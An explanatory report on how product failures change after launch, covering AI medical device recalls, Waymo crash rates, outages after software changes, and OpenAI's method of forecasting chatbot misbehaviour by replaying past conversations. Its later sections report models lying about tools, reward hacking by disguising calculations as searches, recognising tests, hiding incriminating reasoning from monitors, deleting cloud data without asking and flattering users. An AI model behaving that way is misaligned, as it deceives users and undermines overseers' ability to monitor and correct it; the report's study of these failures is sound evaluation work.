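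Most of these devices help doctors read medical images. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) counted 903 devices on the list at the end of August 2024, 692 of them in radiology. About three quarters were software alone, and the rest combined software with a physical device. Nearly all reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. This route doesn't require testing the device on patients first.

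Under federal rules, a recall can mean correcting a device or removing it from the market, as Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. Manufacturers usually start recalls voluntarily.

Clearance and recall dates only approximate when a device was first used and when it first failed. Clearance allows a manufacturer to sell a device, but the first hospital may not use it until months later. A recall begins only after someone has noticed a fault and the manufacturer has decided to act. Both delays make a device's first weeks look safer than they were.

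### A hazard that falls with age

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. Some devices had several recalls, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these, 79 (43.4%) happened within 12 months of clearance. More than half were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for over three years.

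The 43.4% figure is weaker evidence of early failure than it seems. It counts recall events, so one device with ten recalls in its first year adds as much as ten devices with one recall each. It also depends on the ages of the devices. The FDA's list has grown quickly, and any recall by November 2024 of a device cleared that January was necessarily early. Lee and colleagues note that the share is about double the one reported for all 510(k) devices, but a younger group of devices would have a higher share even if the risk of recall at each age were the same.

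A better measure is recall-free survival, the share of devices that have had no recall by a given age. The researchers estimated it with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts only a device's first recall and includes each device only for as long as its history is known. If 3 of 100 devices have a recall in their first year, one-year survival is 97%. If only 60 of the other 97 have been on the market for two years, and 1 of those 60 has a recall in its second year, two-year survival is 97% × 59/60, or 95.4%.

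In the real data, survival was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The hazard in each period follows from the fall in survival:

*hazard per year = ln(survival at start ÷ survival at end) ÷ years*

| Age of device | Recall-free at start | Recall-free at end | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100% | 96.6% | 3.5% |
| Years 2 and 3 | 96.6% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 0.9% |

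The hazard in the first year was about twice as high as in the next two years, and nearly four times as high as in years four and five. These figures are rough because only about 30 devices had their first recall in year one, so chance could move the first-year hazard by about a third either way, and fewer devices were old enough to contribute to the estimate for years four and five. But the decline is probably too large to be due entirely to chance.

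### A hazard that stays the same

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) got a different result from much the same devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They used the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had collected. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of these, a median of 458 days after authorisation.

The researchers then modelled the risk for a baseline device. This was a radiology product from a North American company, combining software and hardware, with no safety reports against it. If the company had reported a clinical study, the estimated risks were as follows.

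| Days since authorisation | Risk of recall by then | Risk per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| 90 | 0.93% | 0.31% |
| 180 | 1.84% | 0.31% |
| 365 | 3.69% | 0.30% |

The risk grows almost exactly in proportion to time, so the device is about as likely to have its first recall in its twelfth month as in its first. But the estimates are very uncertain. Under the model, the one-year risk has a 95% probability of lying between 1.15% and 12.67%. The baseline device is also riskier than most, because most devices on the list are software only.

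### How both results can hold

The two results mostly cover different ages. Lee and colleagues published survival for whole years, so their figures can't show whether the hazard changed within the first year. The estimates by Ren and colleagues stop at the end of that year.

Their model also limits what they could find. It is a Weibull model, in which the hazard is proportional to a power of the device's age:

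*hazard ∝ age^(α − 1)*

The hazard falls throughout the device's life if α is below 1, stays constant if α is exactly 1, and rises if α is above 1. The published risks imply an α of almost exactly 1. But the model uses one α for the device's whole life, so it cannot represent a hazard that stays flat for a year and then drops.

The recall dates suggest a similar pattern. The first quarter of the 43 recalls came within 263 days, the next quarter took another 195 days, and the third took 634. Recalls came slightly faster around the end of the first year than at the beginning, then slowed to about a third of that pace. They slowed partly because fewer devices had been on the market that long, but the slowdown is consistent with the lower hazard that Lee and colleagues found from the second year.

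The average hazard can also fall without any device improving, because fragile devices fail first and drop out of the calculation. Suppose that 7% of devices are fragile, with a constant 45% chance of a first recall each year, and that the other 93% are sound, with a constant 0.3% chance. Recall-free survival would be 96.6% after one year, 93.3% after three and 92.0% after five, almost the same as the real figures.

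Real devices differ in this way. Manufacturers recalled 2.1% of software-only devices and 12.1% of those that included hardware. Ren and colleagues used a model that holds such differences fixed, so it could find a constant hazard for one kind of device while the average across all kinds was falling. But this difference is too small to explain the decline. If the two groups had constant hazards of 1% and 6% a year, the average would fall only from 2.3% to 2.1% over five years. Explaining the decline would require a small group of devices with much higher hazards.

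The clustering of recalls suggests that such a group exists. The 182 recall events affected 60 of the 950 devices, whereas the same number of events distributed at random would have affected about 166. The true clustering is probably weaker, because one fault can produce several recall events. Recall risk also varies among ordinary medical products. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, recall-free survival fell fastest for products such as implants and surgical mesh, and much more slowly for lasers.

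Manufacturers may also have made devices safer by fixing them. Survival figures alone can't show whether products improved or the fragile ones dropped out, since either would lower the average hazard.

The same difficulty would affect a study of chatbots. The medical figures are also of little use for studying a chatbot's launch week. At 0.31% a month, 903 devices would have fewer than three recalls in their first month, too few to show whether the first week was worse than the fourth.

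A chatbot can also have millions of users on its first day, while hospitals probably adopt a new device gradually. If a device's use grows tenfold over its first year and its monthly risk of recall stays the same, the risk per scan falls by 90%. A constant monthly risk could therefore hide a steep fall in failures per scan, but neither study had figures on use.

Updates also complicate the ages, because the FDA's list identifies devices by submission number. A new version that needs its own clearance starts again at age zero, so the early hazard covers some large updates as well as new products.

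### Clinical studies and the risk of recall

Both teams also examined whether devices with clinical evidence had fewer recalls. Lee and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) for recalls of devices with no reported clinical validation, compared with validated devices. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 4% of validated devices had a recall, their odds would be 4 to 96. Multiplying those odds by 2.8 gives a risk of about 10% for devices without reported validation.

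An odds ratio for any recall does not reflect when the recall happened. The researchers partly accounted for this by adjusting for whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020.

Ren and colleagues compared the rates of first recall for devices of the same age. They estimated that the rate was 39% higher at every age for devices whose public documents didn't say whether there had been a clinical study than for devices with a reported study (a hazard ratio of 1.39). The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so it includes 1, which would mean no difference. The researchers still reported an increased risk because they had decided to accept any effect with at least an 80% probability of being real. This is a fairly low standard, and on this evidence alone the link would be doubtful.

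The raw counts in the two studies are closer than these results suggest. In the data used by Ren and colleagues, manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information. The odds of recall were about 3 times as high in the last two groups combined as in the first, close to the odds ratio of 2.8 in the other study. However, both studies started from the FDA's list, so they don't independently confirm each other.

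Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the later model, which shrinks weak effects towards zero and adjusts for more than 30 characteristics. Some of those characteristics are safety problems reported after release, and adjusting for them may remove part of a real effect. For example, if a company skips a clinical study and misses a fault, the fault could lead first to safety reports and then to a recall. Comparing devices with similar safety reports would then hide much of the harm from skipping the study.

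On the other hand, the odds ratio of 2.8 may be too high. Devices without validation could differ from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure, particularly in how much hospitals use them. The same problem affects their finding that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster. But public companies may simply sell more units, and a fault is more likely to come to light in a product that thousands of hospitals use.

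The reported studies were often undemanding. Of the 505 devices with a reported study, Windecker and colleagues could identify only 12 with a randomised trial, and the documents for 259 did not specify the study design. Even a weak study may catch some faults, but these data can't show how much testing is enough.

The kinds of problem may be more relevant to chatbots than the ratios. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports of problems with use, including people not using the software as the manufacturer expected, and no other kind of problem was reported for more devices. Google's AI Overviews had a similar weakness at launch, when the public asked questions that trial users had not.

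### Driverless-car crashes per mile

Driverless cars are one of the few AI products with good public data on how much they are used, but mostly for one company. Since 2021, American regulators have required operators to report crashes nationwide, but not the miles they drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that crash rates are therefore available only for operators that choose to publish their mileage. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that only Waymo publishes this figure for its driverless cars.

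Waymo's early record was good but short. *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) lists no reported injuries in the first million driverless miles. By October 2023 the cars had driven 7.14 million miles, with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, according to Kusano (2023). That rate is based on only about four crashes, so the underlying rate could have been from about 0.2 to 1.4.

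The later figures cover far more driving. Waymo reported 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over the 170.7 million miles driven up to December 2025. Six months later, it reported 0.67 over 271.3 million miles. Both rates are averages over the service's whole history, so they understate any recent change. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives a separate rate for the first half of 2026.

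| City | Public or limited service began | Injury crashes per million miles, to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 0.58 | About 0.5 |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 0.77 | About 0.5 |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 0.90 | About 0.8 |
| Austin | 2024 | 0.65 | About 0.4 |
| All four | | 0.71 | About 0.6 |

The rate fell in every city, but there were only about 54 injury crashes in those six months. Chance alone would produce an overall difference this large roughly one time in four. The figures show no sign of a high early rate followed by a steep fall, although the first few million miles are too few to rule out that pattern.

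Newer cities don't have consistently higher rates either. Los Angeles has the highest rate of the four, and Austin, the newest, has the lowest for 2026. However, IIHS found that from 2021 to 2024 Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers overall but 4% above it in Austin. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The Austin sample was small, so the higher rate there could reflect early problems or chance.

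Waymo's charts are least informative about the period just after a launch. The company leaves a new city out of its comparison with human drivers until it has enough miles for a statistical test. For this reason, it omitted Atlanta from the figures up to December 2025 and first included it the following June (Waymo, 2026). This is statistically reasonable, but readers can't see how a service compares with human drivers in its first months. Waymo also doesn't break down most of its results by software release, because smaller samples would make them less reliable.

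Waymo's record also excludes the companies that did worse. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crashes per mile in San Francisco for driverless trips by Waymo and Cruise between March 2022 and August 2023 and for trips by Uber's human drivers in 2020. Waymo's cars crashed less often than Uber's drivers and Cruise's crashed more often, though Chen and Shladover warned that the samples were too small for firm conclusions. Cruise suspended its service in October 2023. If its cars really were more dangerous, their removal would have improved the industry's average even if Waymo's cars had stayed the same. This could explain some of the slight decline in incidents per mile that Abraham and colleagues found, although that decline was small enough to be due to chance.

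Chatbot companies could copy the method by publishing failures per conversation, but Waymo's stable rate is a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave at launch. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, 11 years before it opened a driverless service to the public, and has expanded city by city. A chatbot can open to much of the world in a day. Many of a new chatbot's first users also try to make it fail, while few people on the road try to make a car crash.

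### Outages that follow a change

Engineers who run online services have long paid attention to a different starting point, the latest software change. In *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, Aldea (2025) examined 348 public software incident reports from 2022 to 2024 and attributed more than half of the incidents to software changes. Aldea also cites earlier research that put the share at 70% at Google and 54% at the Chinese technology company Baidu.

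The 348 reports are not a representative sample. Aldea started with about 1,300 but excluded the shortest, which usually recorded little more than a service's failure and recovery. A company that has traced an outage to a faulty release may write a longer report than one that never found the cause, so the exclusion would inflate the share of incidents attributed to changes. A language model assigned the causes, and it was more than 80% accurate when Aldea checked it against 34 reports labelled by hand.

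Even an accurate figure for the share of outages caused by changes doesn't show how risky each change is. Suppose changes cause six of a service's ten outages in a year, or 60%. If the service makes 500 changes that year, 1.2% of them cause an outage, but if it makes 5,000, only 0.12% do.

Software changes seem to cause a much smaller share of medical AI recalls than of online service failures. Chen, Teng and colleagues found that 68 of 162 recalls were attributed to software design and only seven to software changes. Another 37 were still under investigation, but even if software changes caused all of those, the share would be 27%. This is probably because medical products change less often. Engineers may alter an online service many times a day, while a medical manufacturer may need a new clearance for a significant change.

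Chatbots are much more like online services in this respect. All eight faults described in post-mortems from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic followed a change, although engineers writing post-mortems tend to look for a change. For an established chatbot, time since the last update may therefore predict faults better than time since launch.

The comparison works less well for detecting failures. An outage is obvious within minutes, so engineers can often connect it to the change they have just made, but a drop in answer quality can take weeks to notice, and by then they may have made dozens of other changes.

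### Failures per conversation

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots in the United States encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and their estimate is the nearest equivalent to a crash rate for chatbots. They started with the number of people using chatbots each week. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that share to all chatbots. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how many of those conversations went badly.

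| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | About 4 million | About 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% |

The number of failures rose by about two thirds while the failure rate almost halved. Most of the improvement came nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and updated it in October. The researchers estimated the failure rate at about 60% until July, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. OpenAI published its results by model, so the estimate could change only when the model did and would not show any gradual improvement in between.

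These figures are rough. OpenAI had tested its models on especially difficult conversations, so the true failure rates were probably lower. Other companies' chatbots may not have behaved like ChatGPT. The estimate also includes no test results for models before GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT performed in the months after its launch.

Growth in use can largely offset a fall in the failure rate. On the same assumptions, about 31,000 conversations went wrong in a typical week of January 2024, when 34 million Americans used chatbots weekly, and about 29,000 in a typical week of December 2025, when 243 million did.

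## Testing a model on past conversations to predict its failures

Companies can usually count crashes per mile or bad replies per conversation only after people have started using a product. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation for estimating such rates before release. OpenAI gives a new model people's past conversations with an older one and checks how the new model would have replied.

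### How the method works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model, meaning the one awaiting release, writes the next reply in place of the old model's.
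3. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A language model with fixed instructions checks the replies for each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI grades a sample of real replies in the same way and compares the rates.

Suppose the grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies as harassment, which gives a forecast of 10 per 100,000. If it later flags 15 per 100,000 in real use, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

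OpenAI's usual safety tests include "challenging prompts", which are real requests that its earlier models handled badly. These show how well a model handles hard cases, but not how often hard cases come up. A model that fails 10% of them might fail once in 1,000 ordinary conversations or once in a million. A random sample of past conversations contains hard and easy cases in their usual proportions, so testers don't have to imagine the hard ones.

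The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The same grader produced the forecasts and the later rates, so comparing them tests the simulation but not the grader. If the grader misses some harm, the forecast can match the later rate even though both are wrong.

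### How accurate the forecasts were

The most quoted result is how often each method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model. In the 13 cases, pooled from three launches, where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were cases where they gave no prediction, because they drew no extremist content from either the old model or the new one. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 out of 10. The simulation is probably better, but 13 cases are too few to show by how much.

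Forecasting the actual rates is harder. These are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, including some of the best and worst.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
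| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across the launches. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's gives about the same median error. The researchers had predicted that their forecasts would beat this assumption, but overall they did not. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9, and nobody knows before a launch which kinds will change.

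Still, a forecast of no change can never show a company that something is about to get worse. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. It did not predict the rise in emotional reliance, which was about as steep.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, around the time of GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They made the second set without knowing the outcome, but after OpenAI had released the model. The first set did not beat the forecasts from challenging prompts, or the assumption of no change, by more than chance could explain. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method, and they published the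 results from all three stages.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers measured real use from 7 to 21 days after release, which left out the launch week. They found that rates often varied more within one model's time in use than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Weekly rates per reply could show whether a model's failure rate falls after launch, but the researchers used them to decide how recent the replayed conversations should be.

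### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model does something that earned rewards in training instead of what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in these launches. But users who received a correct sum had little reason to notice the behaviour, let alone post a screenshot of it.

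When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's launch, their automated search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. The result is encouraging but limited, because it concerns one fairly common fault that the company knew about by then.

Finding the fault was easier than forecasting its rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, apart from chance. Most of the largest errors remained, so the main cause was a difference between the simulated setting and the real service rather than a change in what people asked. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

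The researchers suspect the cause was running the model through different software from that used to serve real users, which they say they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports a similar check in which GPT-5.5 answered its own past conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for banned content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. A company that changes its method needs to keep a copy of the old version to check the forecasts it made with it.

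### Models that recognise tests

A safety test can mislead if the model can tell it is being tested. The model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test, but help a real user who asks for the same thing. A test can also overstate failures, since a model may be more careless when it thinks nothing around it is real.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the reasoning the model writes before answering, first for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and then for any thoughts about how people might grade or monitor it.

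| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability, such as coding and maths | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

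The standard tests had obvious signs that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or instructions to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first column measures whether GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, not whether it considered the possibility unprompted. GPT-5.2 also wrote the earlier replies in the simulated conversations, so the comparison doesn't show whether a new model would notice that another model had written them.

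Models that recognise when they are being tested have become a practical problem for outside testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an assessment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

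It's less clear that test recognition has caused any of the well-known launch failures. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic did not name it as a cause in their post-mortems, and most of the other cases have simpler explanations. OpenAI, for example, had no flattery test that GPT-4o could have recognised.

Replaying real conversations avoids most of the giveaways that a model is being tested, but it rarely produces the dangerous situations that safety researchers most want to study. To study those, they have to make artificial tests more convincing. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had software draft several versions of each step in a simulated scenario. A copy of the model under test suggested how to make them more realistic, and the test continued with the most realistic version. This improved realism and compared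 well with using the same computing power to run more tests.

### Coding agents

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model can act. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and each result affects what it does next. OpenAI can't recreate all the systems the agent used as they were at the time, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

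The researchers had a second language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past results, and read-only access to some outside services. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A language model acting as a judge then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the runs apart.

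OpenAI introduced the technique in April in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), where it called its parallel forecasts for ChatGPT "still experimental". In July it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol and found more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. This supports the method, but the simulation was not purely a forecast, because some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using an early version of Sol.

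The September results for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. Across 54,218 simulated tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra was still flagged less often when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, but the models may have had suspicions they didn't write down. The monitor also relied on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra may well be better behaved, but some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour that was harder for the monitor to detect.

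### Whether outsiders can use the method

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could predict a model's failures without them. The study used WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, contributed by people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

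The old public chats were surprisingly useful, with an average error of 2.44-fold for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in tests on the public chats at a rate similar to the real one. But across all five models, 95% of individual forecasts were only within about 11-fold of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could mean a real rate between about 1 and 110. Errors were much larger for faults involving tools and long tasks, which people rarely gave chatbots in 2023.

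Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the errors for concealed uncertainty about tripled. This is plausible, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat conversations. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking made with Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial safety tests, and both rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured other OpenAI models. The agreement also doesn't show that either ranking matches real use, because the other companies' private rates were not available.

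No outside group appears to have replicated OpenAI's main result. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes the method and its limits but reports no independent test. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a related practice at Nubank, which tests customer-service agents in simulations before customers use them. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The paper recommends simulation as a guide for developers, not as an exact copy of real use, so it doesn't confirm OpenAI's forecasts. For a full replication, another large chatbot company would need to publish its forecasts and then the actual failure rates.

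### Which launch failures it could have caught

Replaying past conversations works best for behaviour that is fairly common. OpenAI does not expect to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a chatbot writes a billion replies a day, a failure just below that limit would occur about 5,000 times a day. A failure that happens once in 10 million replies would occur 100 times a day, but a simulation of 1 million replies would have about a 10% chance of including it.

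The past conversations also have to resemble future ones. OpenAI excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let it use their data to improve its models. A new feature may also attract different users or lead existing users to ask for different things.

| Failure | Could replaying past use have exposed it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Probably | Common behaviour in an established product |
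| ChatGPT for Teens | Probably | Teenagers had already asked for essays and help in a crisis |
| Apple's news summaries | Probably | The news alerts existed before the feature did |
| Bing Chat's hostility | Partly | It built up over many of the chatbot's own replies |
| AI Overviews' advice on rocks | Unlikely | Almost nobody had asked the question before |
| Tay's racist posts | Unlikely | The attackers arrived with the launch |
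| Google Earth's fake images | No | Nobody had used the tool before |
| Grok's old instructions | No | xAI did not know it was making the change |

GPT-4o's flattery looks like the incident best suited to this method, since OpenAI had plenty of conversations to replay and the fault appeared in ordinary use. But the test would have caught it only if someone had graded for flattery or the automated search had flagged it as a fault. The poor forecast for emotional reliance in GPT-5.4, a related problem, is a reason for caution. The previous version of GPT-4o was also too flattering, so comparing the two might have shown only a modest increase.

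Simulating only one reply per conversation might have missed Bing Chat's hostility, because the new model would have been continuing conversations in which an earlier model had stayed polite. OpenAI says that simulating several replies did not meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments, but those estimates were for average rates, and Bing Chat's worst conversations were unusually long.

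Apple's case suggests the idea could work for some entirely new products. Apple had no past summaries to replay, but news organisations had published thousands of alerts. Apple could have summarised a year of them and checked each summary against the original. At the invented rate of one serious falsehood per 1,000 summaries, a set of 10,000 would have contained about ten.

Most of the faults this method can find are those that take longest to reach the public record, such as small changes in how often a popular chatbot misleads people. It offers much less protection against the spectacular failures that make companies withdraw a new feature within days.

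Even with an accurate forecast, a company must still decide what rate is acceptable. In July, OpenAI forecast that banned sexual content would be 40% more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, at 0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%. It judged this rate low enough and released the model.

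## Which rollout practices go with fewer incidents

Even a good forecast misses rare failures and new kinds of use, so a company also has to decide how to release the model. It can start with a few users, ask outsiders to test the product, give someone the power to block the launch, keep an earlier version ready, and monitor for problems afterwards. There are good reasons to expect each practice to help, but no published study appears to show whether AI developers that use them have fewer incidents. Most of the numbers on these practices come from ordinary software.

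### The arithmetic of a staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company releases a product to a small share of users and widens the share if no problem appears. If people have 10 million conversations a day with a chatbot, a new version that fails badly in one of every 100,000 would fail about 100 times a day if released to everyone at once.

| Share of users | Conversations per day | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one that day |
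|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 1 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 10 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

If failures are independent, the last column follows from the one before it:

*chance of at least one failure = 1 − e^(−expected failures)*

If a service handles 10 million conversations a day, keeping a new version at 1% of traffic for three days gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations. For a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, reaching the same chance would take 300 days at 1%, although the failure would happen about once a day after full release.

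A failure during the first stage helps the company only if someone recognises it. Suppose the product fails once a day at the 1% stage, and users report one failure in 20. That stage then produces one report every 20 days on average, while full release produces five a day. To an outsider, the failures would seem to start at full release.

The company's own metrics may not show the failure either. If users give a thumbs-down in 1% of conversations, the 1% stage of the rollout produces about 1,000 thumbs-downs a day. That number typically varies by about 30 by chance, so even ten more would not be noticeable. The company needs a metric for the particular failure, which means someone has to have anticipated it.

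How much harm a staged rollout prevents depends heavily on detection. Suppose a new version would cause 100 failures a day at full release, and users report one failure in 20. The company acts after five reports, then needs a day to restore the old version. It takes about 100 failures to produce five reports, whether the new version has reached 1% of users or all of them. At full release, another 100 failures happen during the day of repair, for a total of about 200. At 1%, only one more happens, for a total of about 101. Staging cuts the harm by about half, but the five reports take more than three months to arrive. If a monitor recognised every failure and the company acted on the first one, the totals would be 101 at full release and 2 at 1%.

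A staged rollout limits how many people encounter a fault before the company finds it, but it doesn't make the model itself safer. It also keeps some faults from becoming public. Someone reading an incident database can't tell a fault that harmed a few people without publicity from one that never happened.

### What software companies have measured

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta releases software changes in stages. Many changes go first to a test system that receives copies of real traffic, then to a few machines or a small region, then more widely. At each stage, software compares the changed machines with unchanged ones, for example on how often requests fail. Comparing the two groups at the same time works better than using a fixed limit, because both groups get the same daily and weekly swings in traffic. If the changed machines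 do worse, most of Meta's systems automatically restore the previous version.

Engineers can skip some checks on the smallest groups because, as in the 1% stage above, too few failures would occur to tell a fault from chance. A company therefore learns least from the stage that puts the fewest people at risk.

According to KL and colleagues, the system prevents a significant number of serious incidents each year that every earlier test had missed, but they don't give the number or compare Meta's record with a period before the system existed. They measured a fall in false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, and two senior engineers who reviewed 500 random failures broadly confirmed the lower figure. False alarms matter because engineers who get too many stop investigating. But KL and colleagues don't publish how many real faults the checks catch, and the false alarm figure can't show this,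 since a check that never fires has no false alarms either.

Spotify's teams reverse about 42% of the experiments they launch because a measure they were not trying to improve got worse, such as crashes or the length of listening sessions. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, no offline evaluation had flagged these problems. Spotify's *What is a Product Experimentation?* reports more than 10,000 experiments a year, which would mean over 4,000 reversals. This is good evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss. However, most of these faults would never have become incidents, since slightly shorter listening sessions are a problem mainly for Spotify. Spotify also has a reason to make experiments look valuable, because it sells its experimentation software.

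Spotify has a rule for experiments that would be useful for AI launches. According to its *Beyond Winning*, the company records an experiment as having taught it nothing if the experiment found no change but was too small to detect one in every measure that matters. Under a similar rule, a day without incidents while 1% of users have access to a chatbot would not count as evidence that the chatbot is safe.

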